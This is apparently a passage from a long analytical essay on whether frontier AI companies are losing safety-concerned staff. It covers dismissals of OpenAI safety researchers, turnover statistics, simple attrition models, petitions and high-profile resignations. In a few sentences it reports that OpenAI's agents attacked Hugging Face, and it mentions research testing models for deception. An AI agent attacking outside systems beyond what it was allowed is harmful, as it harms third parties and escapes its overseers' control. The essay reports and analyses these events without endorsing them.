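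Later that month, Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that he and the others were hearing from colleagues who were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. Wang said in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that she feared employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, letting auditors into the building would achieve less than it seems, because they can rarely learn from logs and test results which worries the staff dropped.

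Many news outlets repeated these warnings. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, for instance, quotes the letter and Wang's posts. But the reports all trace back to the same three people, who are in a dispute with OpenAI and have not named the colleagues or said how many there were.

Korbak's statement would be true whether few or many staff were frightened. Suppose each of the three stayed in touch with 30 different colleagues. If 5% of those colleagues were frightened and said so, the three would hear from four or five people. If half were frightened and said so, they would hear from 45. The people who keep in touch with someone after a dismissal are also likely to be friends who share that person's views, and some may exaggerate their fears out of sympathy. Others may be too frightened to get in touch, given that OpenAI's investigators had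 asked to see the researchers' private messages. Second-hand reports are therefore poor evidence of how common fear is, but fear is also one reason people don't give first-hand reports.

In a statement that Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI's research leaders replied that safety and research debates "happen every day" at the company and are "often spirited and highly critical". They have seen far more of those debates than any outsider, but a company of thousands would have debates every day even if half the critics had gone quiet. Senior managers are also badly placed to notice the change, because they are the people frightened employees would most want to hide their criticism from.

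An unnamed research leader had tried to reassure staff in an internal memo, which OpenAI says it circulated before the three published their letter. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote, according to KJZZ. thezvi argues that such assurances are weak evidence because OpenAI would give them whether or not they were true. He thinks the company has to do something that would hurt it if it didn't mean what it said, such as showing over time that outspoken staff do not suffer in their careers. He accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals that it cannot easily share.

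He also noticed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI did not comment. Fear could explain that silence, but so could legal advice, ignorance of the facts, or a belief that the company was right. Forlini reported that people inside OpenAI seemed to have kept arguing about the dismissals. If so, staff were still willing to discuss at least one very sensitive subject with each other.

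OpenAI has better evidence than anyone has published. It could compare the number of safety objections staff recorded per model launch before and after 1 October, and check whether fewer people asked to work with outside evaluators. A fall could mean that staff were afraid, or that the autumn's models gave them less to object to. The second explanation would be less likely if the fall were concentrated in the three researchers' old teams.

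### When silence turns into belief

An employee who keeps quiet about her concerns for a month still has them, but after three years of silence she may not. The people who stayed would then actually be less concerned, and making it safer to speak would not reverse that.

Cognitive dissonance is one way this could happen. In 1959, the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. They paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so those students could go on thinking the tasks were dull, while the students who got $1 had little excuse for lying and eased their discomfort by partly believing what they had said.

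If this applies to AI companies, high pay should help people keep their doubts. An engineer with $10 million in unvested shares knows she praised the launch to protect them. Someone who only kept quiet has no lie to justify, although she may still be uncomfortable building something that worries her. The evidence is also less secure than its fame suggests. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment in dozens of laboratories, asking people to write essays against their own opinions. People who felt free to refuse did not change their minds more than those who felt they had no choice, although the theory predicts that they would.

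Pay would have the opposite effect if people reason towards whatever conclusion suits them. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people do this, but only as far as they can find a justification that seems reasonable. The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within 20 years is so uncertain that a well-paid engineer could lower her estimate from 20% to 5% without noticing her bias. She would find it much harder to persuade herself that OpenAI's agents had not broken into Hugging Face. Motivated reasoning should therefore affect beliefs about distant dangers more than beliefs about documented incidents.

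Socialisation mostly affects newer staff, who learn from colleagues what counts as a normal worry. Kuran thought preference falsification could change beliefs in this way over a generation. Once people stop making an argument in public, newcomers never hear it, and they come to sincerely believe what their elders only pretended to believe. In a fast-growing company, most people may be newcomers within a few years, so this could happen quickly. Private friendships, online forums and former colleagues who speak to the press would slow the process by keeping the argument in circulation.

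People also change their minds because they learn something. A researcher who expected models to deceive their makers might test them for two years, find less deception than she feared, and reasonably worry less. A colleague who read the logs of the Hugging Face attack had good reason to become more worried. No one appears to have followed the same AI employees over several years, so nobody knows how most of their views have changed or why.

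### Telling silence from conversion

In a meeting, a frightened critic looks the same as a former critic who has stopped worrying, but they should behave differently when the pressure lifts. Frightened people can start speaking within days, as in the threshold model, where a small drop in everyone's caution got all 99 people speaking again, while people who have changed their minds would need a new reason to worry. Kuran used this difference to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents. Discontent had been widespread for years, but each person could see only how few others expressed it.

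A sudden burst of criticism does not prove that people had been hiding their views, because an alarming event can change many minds at once. Asking people afterwards what they used to think does not help much. Kuran pointed out that once an opinion becomes safe or fashionable, people have a reason to claim they held it all along.

Survey researchers could measure silence more directly with a list experiment. They give half the staff four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My company is taking unacceptable risks". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40% of staff agree with the sensitive statement, yet almost nobody has revealed their own answer. If only 10% agree when asked directly under their own names, about 30% are hiding their view. If both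 figures are 10%, the staff really are unconcerned. Repeating this each year would show whether a fall in objections came from silence or from a change in beliefs.

The method needs many respondents. With 200 in each group and typical variation in the answers, the estimate of 40% could be off by about 20 points either way. With 2,000 in each group, the margin falls to about six points. A large company could use it for its whole workforce, but not for a safety team of 50, where the answer would matter most.

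The other chance to compare what people said with what they thought comes when they leave. Jacob Coxon signed the July petition under his own name while he worked at Anthropic. He went much further when he resigned in September, according to Hindustan Times, warning that some of the people who build AI see a real risk that it will kill everyone. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had come as a shock, and he resigned within days of it. On that account, he had little to hide before the report and spoke soon after reading it, rather than holding his view for months until he was free to express it.

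## The view that departures are ordinary turnover made good by hiring

People who see the departures as ordinary turnover think commentators notice the few who resign in protest and overlook the hundreds who join. Jacob Coxon said publicly why he was leaving Anthropic, but most people who leave an AI company do not, and many leave for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a better offer or a start-up of their own. A company that loses ten safety researchers and hires fifteen ends up with more, and the new researchers may be just as worried as the people they replaced.

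### A market in which almost everyone moves

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading AI companies as a tightly connected group that hires from the same small pool of researchers. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, lost four co-founders in a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, had led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024 and was reportedly returning there to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Her return would therefore not fill the safety post she had left.

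Researchers told Axios that they move for money, computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own approach. Jan Leike complained about a shortage of computing power when he left OpenAI. A safety researcher who moves to get more computing power may therefore be doing what any ambitious researcher would do, even if the shortage had a political cause.

Two firms have tried to measure staff movement. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles from 2023 and 2024 to work out how many recruits were still with the same employer after two years. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's results. The retention figures below are SignalFire's and the rest are Zeki's.

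| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Hires per leaver | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | – |

The figures for hires per leaver cover 2025, except Google DeepMind's, which covers the third quarter of 2026. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each person who left.

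SignalFire found that OpenAI kept about the same share of its recruits as Meta did, though it had to measure Meta as a whole company. This supports the ordinary-turnover view, since the period included the attempt to remove Sam Altman and the end of the Superalignment team. But safety staff are such a small part of OpenAI that half of them could have left without much effect on the company's retention rate.

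The two sources also imply roughly similar departure rates, although the periods they cover do not match exactly. If 67% of recruits stay for two years, about 18% leave each year. On Zeki's figures, an OpenAI research staff of 100 would grow by 97 in a year while hiring 5.7 people for each one who left, which works out at about 118 hires and 21 leavers.

Both firms benefit from interest in the market for AI talent. SignalFire invests in AI start-ups and promotes the database it used for its report, and Zeki is a data company. People are often slow to update LinkedIn after they leave a job, which makes retention look better than it is. Zeki left out managers, executives and non-technical staff, so it will have missed many of the people who run safety teams or write safety policy.

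People who leave AI labs often go to a direct competitor. According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. It attributed these ratios partly to Anthropic's novelty, the freedom it gives researchers and the popularity of its Claude models among developers. Some engineers may also have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but SignalFire did not ask them.

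Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan mostly commercial reasons for departures from the company, including cash offers from rivals, low morale and shares in companies about to go public. DeepMind had also reorganised around its Gemini models and made it harder to publish research. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Such departures can still change who remains, because they remove people who prefer open-ended science to product work. It is not known whether those people also worry more about catastrophe.

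### The example company, doubling every year

In the earlier calculation for a company of constant size, the share of highly concerned staff fell from 20% to 7.7%. A second case keeps the same assumptions, except that the company doubles in size every year. The company starts with 1,000 employees, 200 of them concerned. Each year 30% of the concerned staff and 10% of the others leave, and 20% of recruits are concerned.

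In the first year, 60 concerned employees and 80 others leave, so 860 people stay. To reach 2,000 employees, the company has to hire 1,140 people, of whom 228 are concerned. It ends the year with 140 + 228 = 368 concerned employees, or 18.4% of its staff, compared with 16.8% if its size had stayed constant.

For any starting share x, count the company's size at the start of the year as 1. The people who stay make up 0.7x + 0.9(1 − x), which simplifies to 0.9 − 0.2x. The company has to reach a size of 2, so it hires 1.1 + 0.2x. A fifth of the recruits are concerned, which adds 0.22 + 0.04x. Therefore:

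next share = (0.7x + 0.22 + 0.04x) / 2 = 0.37x + 0.11

The share stops falling when x = 0.37x + 0.11, which gives x = 0.11 / 0.63, or about 17.5%.

The same reasoning works for any growth rate. Let *g* be the yearly growth as a fraction, so that doubling is *g* = 1, and let H be the number of recruits as a fraction of the staff at the start of the year. As before, *a* and *b* are the departure rates of concerned and other staff, and *r* is the concerned share of recruits. Once the share has settled, both groups grow at the rate *g*, so each needs enough recruits to cover its growth as well as its losses:

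rH = (g + a)x

(1 − r)H = (g + b)(1 − x)

Dividing one equation by the other gives:

x / (1 − x) = [r / (1 − r)] × (g + b) / (g + a)

With no growth, the last fraction is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. With doubling, it is 1.1 / 1.3, or about 0.85. Concerned staff still leave three times as fast as everyone else, but most people in the company arrived too recently for the difference to have had much effect.

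The formula can also use the growth rates Zeki found. The departure rates are still invented, so the results below are not estimates of how many people at these companies are concerned.

| Yearly growth | Final share if 20% of recruits are concerned | Final share if 10% of recruits are concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| 27% (Google DeepMind) | 14.0% | 6.7% |
| 97% (OpenAI) | 17.4% | 8.6% |
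| 100% | 17.5% | 8.6% |
| 152% (Anthropic) | 18.2% | 9.0% |

At a company that doubles every year, the faster departures of concerned staff lower their final share only from 20% to 17.5%. Halving the share of recruits who are concerned lowers it by another nine points. Hiring is therefore a better first check than resignations on whether such a company is becoming less cautious.

Fast growth can also speed up a change. If only 10% of recruits are concerned, the concerned share of staff drops from 20% to 12.7% in one year at the doubling company, but only to 15.4% at the company of constant size. If recruits always match the current staff, the share still falls towards zero, though it takes ten years to reach 8%.

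No company can double its staff for ever. If growth stopped when the share reached 17.5% and nothing else changed, the share would fall to 11.7% within three years and keep falling towards 7.7%, because the difference in departure rates that rapid hiring had hidden would remain.

It is realistic for now to assume that staff numbers double each year. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, according to The Information. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that it had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000. From late 2023 to March 2026, its staff slightly more than doubled each year on average.

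Anthropic grew even faster. Palazzolo's organisation chart in *Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's headcount at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. But Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) puts it at 4,747 that June. Anthropic can hardly have hired 1,700 people in a month, so either at least one figure must be badly wrong or the two must count different people. Outside estimates of its safety staff are therefore unlikely to agree either.

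### Whom the companies hire

OpenAI planned to hire mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales in 2026, according to Fortune. Even if it filled every vacant safety post, safety staff could become a smaller share of the company. That might not matter if the safety team can run all the tests it needs, but it would matter more if safety depends on having someone worried about it in every meeting where a product team makes a decision.

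The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, looked at where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire from. Google was the most common source for both Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Meta. Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks were also on both lists. Engineers from these firms may worry about AI as much as anyone, but they did not choose their last job because of that worry, as someone from a safety nonprofit probably did. Such nonprofits are too small to appear among the top sources or to supply a fifth of the recruits at a company that hires thousands.

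Wealth may also change who applies. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that new staff were coming for the money rather than the mission. If he was right, the share of Anthropic's recruits who worry about safety could fall even without retaliation or a change in how it interviews people. Amodei has seen far more applicants than any outsider, but the account of his concern comes from one unnamed source.

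A company could also screen out people it expects to object. An interviewer might reject a candidate who has signed open letters and honestly describe the reason as poor fit. But a record of raising concerns can show that a candidate understands the work, and a manager hiring a safety researcher may prefer someone who has published warnings. Comparing the offers made to outspoken and quiet candidates with similar qualifications would help show which is more common. No AI company has published such a comparison.

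OpenAI hired outspoken people after the departures of 2024. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni joined after their 2025 paper on keeping models' reasoning readable, as Hindustan Times reported. Jasmine Wang, a 2019 intern on OpenAI's policy research team, returned in 2025, according to Korbak and colleagues. These hires suggest that OpenAI was not screening out everyone likely to make trouble over safety.

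Their recruitment is good evidence against a complete filter, but OpenAI dismissed all three in October 2026, less than two years after each had joined or returned. Whatever the reason, recruits who leave this soon do little to replace experienced staff. OpenAI would have to refill the same posts every couple of years to keep the same number of staff, and it may find fewer candidates after such a public dispute.

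### What became of OpenAI's AGI safety staff

The best-known count of safety departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo. In August 2024 he told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, by which he meant ensuring that future systems as capable as people would not cause a catastrophe, and that about 16 remained. He said the others had left one by one over the year, and described this as "people sort of individually giving up".

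This was Kokotajlo's own tally of people he knew, and he had left OpenAI in April. Goldman named ten of those who left, including Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever, but did not list all 30. Kokotajlo left out staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. He said he could not speak for everyone's reasons, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it.

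The losses were too large to be ordinary turnover. SignalFire's figure for OpenAI implies a departure rate of 18% a year, at which a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. This group lost about 14. The comparison is rough because SignalFire measured new recruits in all kinds of jobs, but 14 departures would be far more than expected even if the normal rate were twice as high.

Team members also influence each other, so two leaders who resign in the same week can prompt several colleagues to leave. DeepMind's AlphaFold team, whose work on protein structure won a Nobel Prize, is a useful comparison because the reported reasons for its departures do not include any dispute over catastrophic risk. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people credited on the team's best-known paper, published in 2021, had since left DeepMind. That is almost the same proportion as in Kokotajlo's count,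 but the departures took place over about five years instead of eight months.

Nobody has published a later count using Kokotajlo's definition. The 373 safety staff whom Glass.ai found at four companies include people who work on current products, so that figure cannot show whether OpenAI replaced the 14. Some of the 16 may also have left, and others may have moved into teams with different names.

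OpenAI has at least continued to employ people in these jobs. Akrolsmir's saved copy of the July 2026 Pacing the Frontier petition includes a manager for "monitorability and alignment science" at OpenAI, an alignment research scientist and a staff member working on "misalignment preparedness". The petition only names people who chose to sign, so there may be many more.

At least five of the ten people Goldman named as having left signed the same petition while working at other companies. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov were at Anthropic, and John Schulman was chief scientist at Thinking Machines. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Sutskever signed while at his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

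Whether their work elsewhere makes up for OpenAI's loss depends on the danger. A safety method that Kirchner develops at Anthropic may help every company if Anthropic publishes it. But he cannot sit in an OpenAI meeting and object to the release of a particular model.

### What the July petition measures

Support for the petition Pacing the Frontier clearly extended beyond the safety teams. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed it, more than all the safety staff Glass.ai counted at four companies. Unless that count was far too low, many of the OpenAI signers must have had other jobs. The copied list includes a labour economist, robotics engineers and people who help customers use OpenAI's products.

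The signers at OpenAI were only between 5% and 9% of its staff, since the company had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have about 8,000. At Anthropic, 533 people had signed on the first day, or between 11% and 18% of staff, depending on which headcount is right. The 191 signers at Google and 62 at Meta were tiny fractions of those companies, where most employees do not work on frontier AI.

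The petition also asked for much less than its title suggests. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, it urged the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Fortune (2026) described this ability to slow down as something to use if it ever became necessary. An engineer who thinks the risk is small could therefore sign as a precaution, while a colleague who wants to stop development immediately might refuse because the request is too weak.

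Signing the petition did not mean opposing management either. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic declared its support in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI also endorsed the petition.

A February 2026 letter asked more of its signers' employers than the July petition did. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had declared solidarity with Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. At the time, the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused. The July petition had 521 signers from the same two companies on its first day. Staff may have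 found it safer to agree with management than to pressure it. But the letter and the petition were about different subjects, and the February count came from an early report.

People also chose whether to sign, which could make the staff look either more or less concerned than they are. Enthusiasts look for petitions, while someone who is worried but busy may never open the link. A random sample would avoid much of this problem. If OpenAI anonymously asked 200 randomly chosen employees whether AI development was moving too fast, and all of them answered, the result would usually be within seven percentage points of the figure for the whole company. Those 200 answers would give a better estimate of what staff think than 394 volunteers would.

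The petition is therefore evidence only against the strongest form of the filtering view, in which pressure drives out nearly everyone who worries about the pace of AI. It cannot rule out a moderate decline in concern, since it could have drawn 394 signatures whether concern at the company had halved or doubled since 2023.

### Experience and authority

A company can replace everyone who leaves and still lose its most influential people. In the example of the doubling company, 17.6% of the whole staff are concerned after three years. But only about 69 of the original 200 concerned people remain, along with 583 of the other 800, so just 10.5% of the remaining original staff are concerned. If the company picks its managers from people with at least three years' service, its managers will be less concerned than the rest of the staff, even if it ignores candidates' views when promoting them.

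New staff also have to learn how a company works. A safety researcher who has been there for five years may know which executive can delay a launch and which of the company's past promises to cite. Her replacement may be a better scientist and still need a year to learn these things, during which the company might release several models.

Newcomers can also influence an organisation by outnumbering existing staff. In the example, 57% of employees at the end of the first year had joined during that year. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view in a company "is shaped by what the majority thinks", as well as by people's incentives. If most newcomers are unconcerned, the experienced safety staff's worries may seem strange to colleagues who missed the earlier arguments. Newcomers who are concerned could revive arguments that longer-serving staff had given up on.

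The evidence from OpenAI's most senior posts is mixed. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety, both signed the petition. They have authority, and their public positions are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI promotes only people who are unconcerned about safety.

OpenAI was slower to replace safety-focused directors on its board, which by Goldman's account lost three of them after the failed attempt to remove Altman. It appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, in August 2024. Kolter may be as cautious as any of the three, but a board with one such specialist will probably hear different arguments from a board with several.

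A job title also reveals little about what its holder can do. If a company gives a new head of safety twice as many staff but takes away the power to delay a launch, the post has become weaker despite the larger team. Outsiders could look for cases where a safety team delayed a release, but companies rarely say who asked for a delay, and a team with influence may get problems fixed before a delay is needed.

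### The records only companies have

AI companies could test the ordinary-turnover view with records they already keep. The simplest test would be to compare the share of safety researchers who were still there after two years with the share of other researchers who joined in the same year and at the same level. If the shares were similar, safety staff departures would be ordinary turnover in a busy job market. If safety researchers left much sooner, the companies could check whether those who left had gone to better-paid jobs, to safety work elsewhere or to no job at all.

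Data from one team in a single year would not be enough to show whether departures exceed ordinary turnover. At a departure rate of 18%, a team of 30 would lose five or six people in an average year, but anything from two to ten could easily happen by chance. Pooling data from several companies or years would give a clearer answer, provided that everyone used the same definition of safety staff and kept it when teams were renamed.

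Outsiders can measure part of this turnover by counting how many authors of each company's main safety papers still work there, as Zeki did for the AlphaFold paper, and doing the same for papers on making models more capable. The count would miss people who do not publish, and would be least reliable for a company that restricts publishing. It would still be better than the resignation posts and estimates from memory that people rely on now.

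Outsiders cannot see the hiring records, which matter most at a fast-growing company. The records would show how many people applied for each safety post, how long it stayed empty, what the person hired had done before and who turned the offer down. OpenAI could also say how many of the 30 people in Kokotajlo's count it replaced and whether their successors do the same work.

Even complete staff records would not include employees' opinions. To track those, a company would need to ask recruits how worried they are when they join, ask again each year, and keep the answers of people who later leave. Some companies may already ask similar questions in staff surveys, but any results are private, and employees who doubted that the surveys were anonymous may not have answered honestly.

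## What concerned staff achieve by staying and by leaving

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He still works on the same dangers and may now influence more than one developer. People who think leaving moves a researcher's influence rather than destroying it have cases like his in mind. Those who recommend staying reply that people who leave lose access to unreleased models and the chance to object before a decision is final.

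The choice also depends on the job. A safety researcher's resignation costs the company some of its safety work, while the resignation of an engineer who makes models more capable slows the company slightly, which a worried engineer may count as a benefit. Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, two of the best-known people to leave in 2026, both worked on making models more capable.

### Founding a rival company

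The most consequential departures began in December 2020, when Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice-president of research. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the idea behind it was that a company that built AI carefully could make everyone's models safer, because competitors would copy its published safety methods and have to match its practices to attract the same people.

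He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, people who never worked at OpenAI can put pressure on it by refusing its offers. But he did not name a practice that spread this way, and he has an obvious interest in people believing the claim. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so competitors may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about them.

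OpenAI soon had new safety researchers after Anthropic's founders left. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead its alignment work. When he fell out with OpenAI's leaders three years later, he could move to Anthropic. So could William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, former OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By giving unhappy safety staff somewhere to go, Anthropic's founders made threats to leave OpenAI more believable and made OpenAI more likely to lose those staff.

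A common objection to founding a safer AI company is that it adds another competitor. Events in 2022 give this objection some support. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model that spring and kept it for research instead of releasing it. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours of an Anthropic chatbot. If that account is right, Anthropic sped up the race even while holding back its own product. OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot soon anyway, so the rumours may have brought the release forward by months rather than years.

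Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, thinks the damage went much further. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team before leaving. In his view, the company accelerated the race by advancing the technology, helping Chinese developers who trained their models on Claude's outputs, and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He was well placed to observe Anthropic's decisions, but he could not know how fast its competitors would have moved without it.

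Amodei accepts part of the objection. He writes that being the leading company lets Anthropic pull others towards better practices more forcefully, but also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. Zvi uses this admission against him, arguing that if Anthropic could get most of the benefit from second place, the extra speed needed to be first is hard to justify. Settling this would require knowing how much influence a company loses when it drops to second place, which neither of them estimates.

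Zarkesh also describes a problem that could affect anyone who leaves to found a safer company. Much of Anthropic's case for building powerful AI rests on distrust of the other companies that would otherwise lead. Trusting those companies more would weaken the case, so Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep distrusting them. He worries that this will hinder an agreement to slow down, since every company would have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the agreement.

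### Leaving and speaking out

Most staff who leave and want to change something make a public statement rather than found a company. Supporters then tend to credit them with any change that follows. To judge whether they deserve that credit, it helps to ask whether the change was already under way and what reason the people who made it gave.

The letter *A Right to Warn* was published on 4 June 2024. Its thirteen signers asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not punish employees who disclosed confidential information about risks. OpenAI had already agreed in May to drop its non-disparagement clause, and, according to AIWI, its anonymous hotline had been running since April. Anthropic later said it had started removing similar terms on 1 June. These changes came before the letter, so they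 cannot have been responses to it.

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Kelsey Piper's reporting on it, explain the changes to the agreements much better than the later letter, which Kokotajlo also helped organise. AIWI gives both April and October 2024 as the date OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. If October is right, the letter may have contributed, although by then OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the US financial regulator and five senators had written to Sam Altman.

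The letter's signers probably had more influence on lawmakers. Saunders testified to the Senate in September 2024, and AIWI says the case as a whole shaped several later whistleblower bills. The letter's influence would be hard to separate from that of the exit agreements, which had already angered some of the same politicians.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 got far more attention. His post on X drew more than 115 million views, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested but still held equity in OpenAI.

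Comparing Coxon with Mrinank Sharma helps to explain the response. Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, announced his resignation in February 2026 in a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore complained in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that the letter contained almost no specifics. Sharma had much more standing in AI safety than Coxon, but his letter caused far less alarm.

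Coxon wrote more plainly, though he did not reveal any wrongdoing either. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and he rejects the label "whistleblower". In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks the timing mattered most. Researchers had given similar warnings for years, but by September the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's breakthrough on a famous math problem had made more people ready to listen.

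Coxon also had help. He arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and researchers at safety nonprofits quickly spread his statements. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thinks this was opportunistic rather than a planned political campaign, and that nobody involved expected the post to spread so far. Coxon remembers noticing Kokotajlo's departure when they both worked at OpenAI. An early exit that appears to achieve little can therefore still influence or assist a later one, although Coxon's memory of one colleague is weak evidence that this happens often.

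Some of the reactions were clearly responses to Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger's statements mattered because Coxon had made a claim about his colleagues' private beliefs, which only they could confirm.

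Politicians also responded to Coxon's resignation. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan told Congress to act, but she had introduced a bill on advanced AI before the resignation.

It is much harder to say whether Coxon caused Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, which came within days of the resignation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which is Coxon's resignation: AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A chief executive might prefer not to credit a former employee, but Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees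 have, and a company would normally need more than a few days to agree to that.

Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how many people paid attention. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the resignation had already brought worries about safety into the mainstream. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China called the executives' warnings fearmongering.

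A company can also weaken a leaver's criticism by agreeing with most of it. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that Coxon had been criticising the industry rather than Anthropic. But Mint's *'World has to work together...'* also quotes Coxon's post, in which Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". Amodei's account was partly fair, because Coxon did think Anthropic was the more responsible of the two.

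David Robinson then resigned from OpenAI in early October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) describes Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, in which he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked as AI became more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear plants do, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

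OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. It had also just shelved the launch of a new model that failed its internal safety tests. OpenAI made that decision before Robinson's essay and had been dealing with security incidents for months, so there is little reason to credit him with either step. His departure did have a downside, because he had led the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports. His successor may do the job equally well, but readers cannot easily tell when such a report leaves something out.

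Zarkesh resigned about two weeks before Coxon but did not make his reasons public until 26 November, in a letter he updated on 1 December. The letter is too recent to have had a measurable effect. He addressed it to his former colleagues, so even if it succeeds, much of the change may happen in private conversations at Anthropic. He credits the company with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as a grudge.

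Zarkesh also says that leaving changed what he believed. After hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, he realised how far he had been reasoning towards conclusions that suited him. People who argue about influence tend to overlook this benefit of leaving. But someone who spends three months talking mainly to a company's critics and competitors may pick up their biases instead.

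### What staff have changed from inside

Google's staff won one of the clearest victories for employee protest at a technology company. In 2018 Google was supplying technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April asking the company to withdraw. About 4,000 eventually signed, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. A week later the company published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

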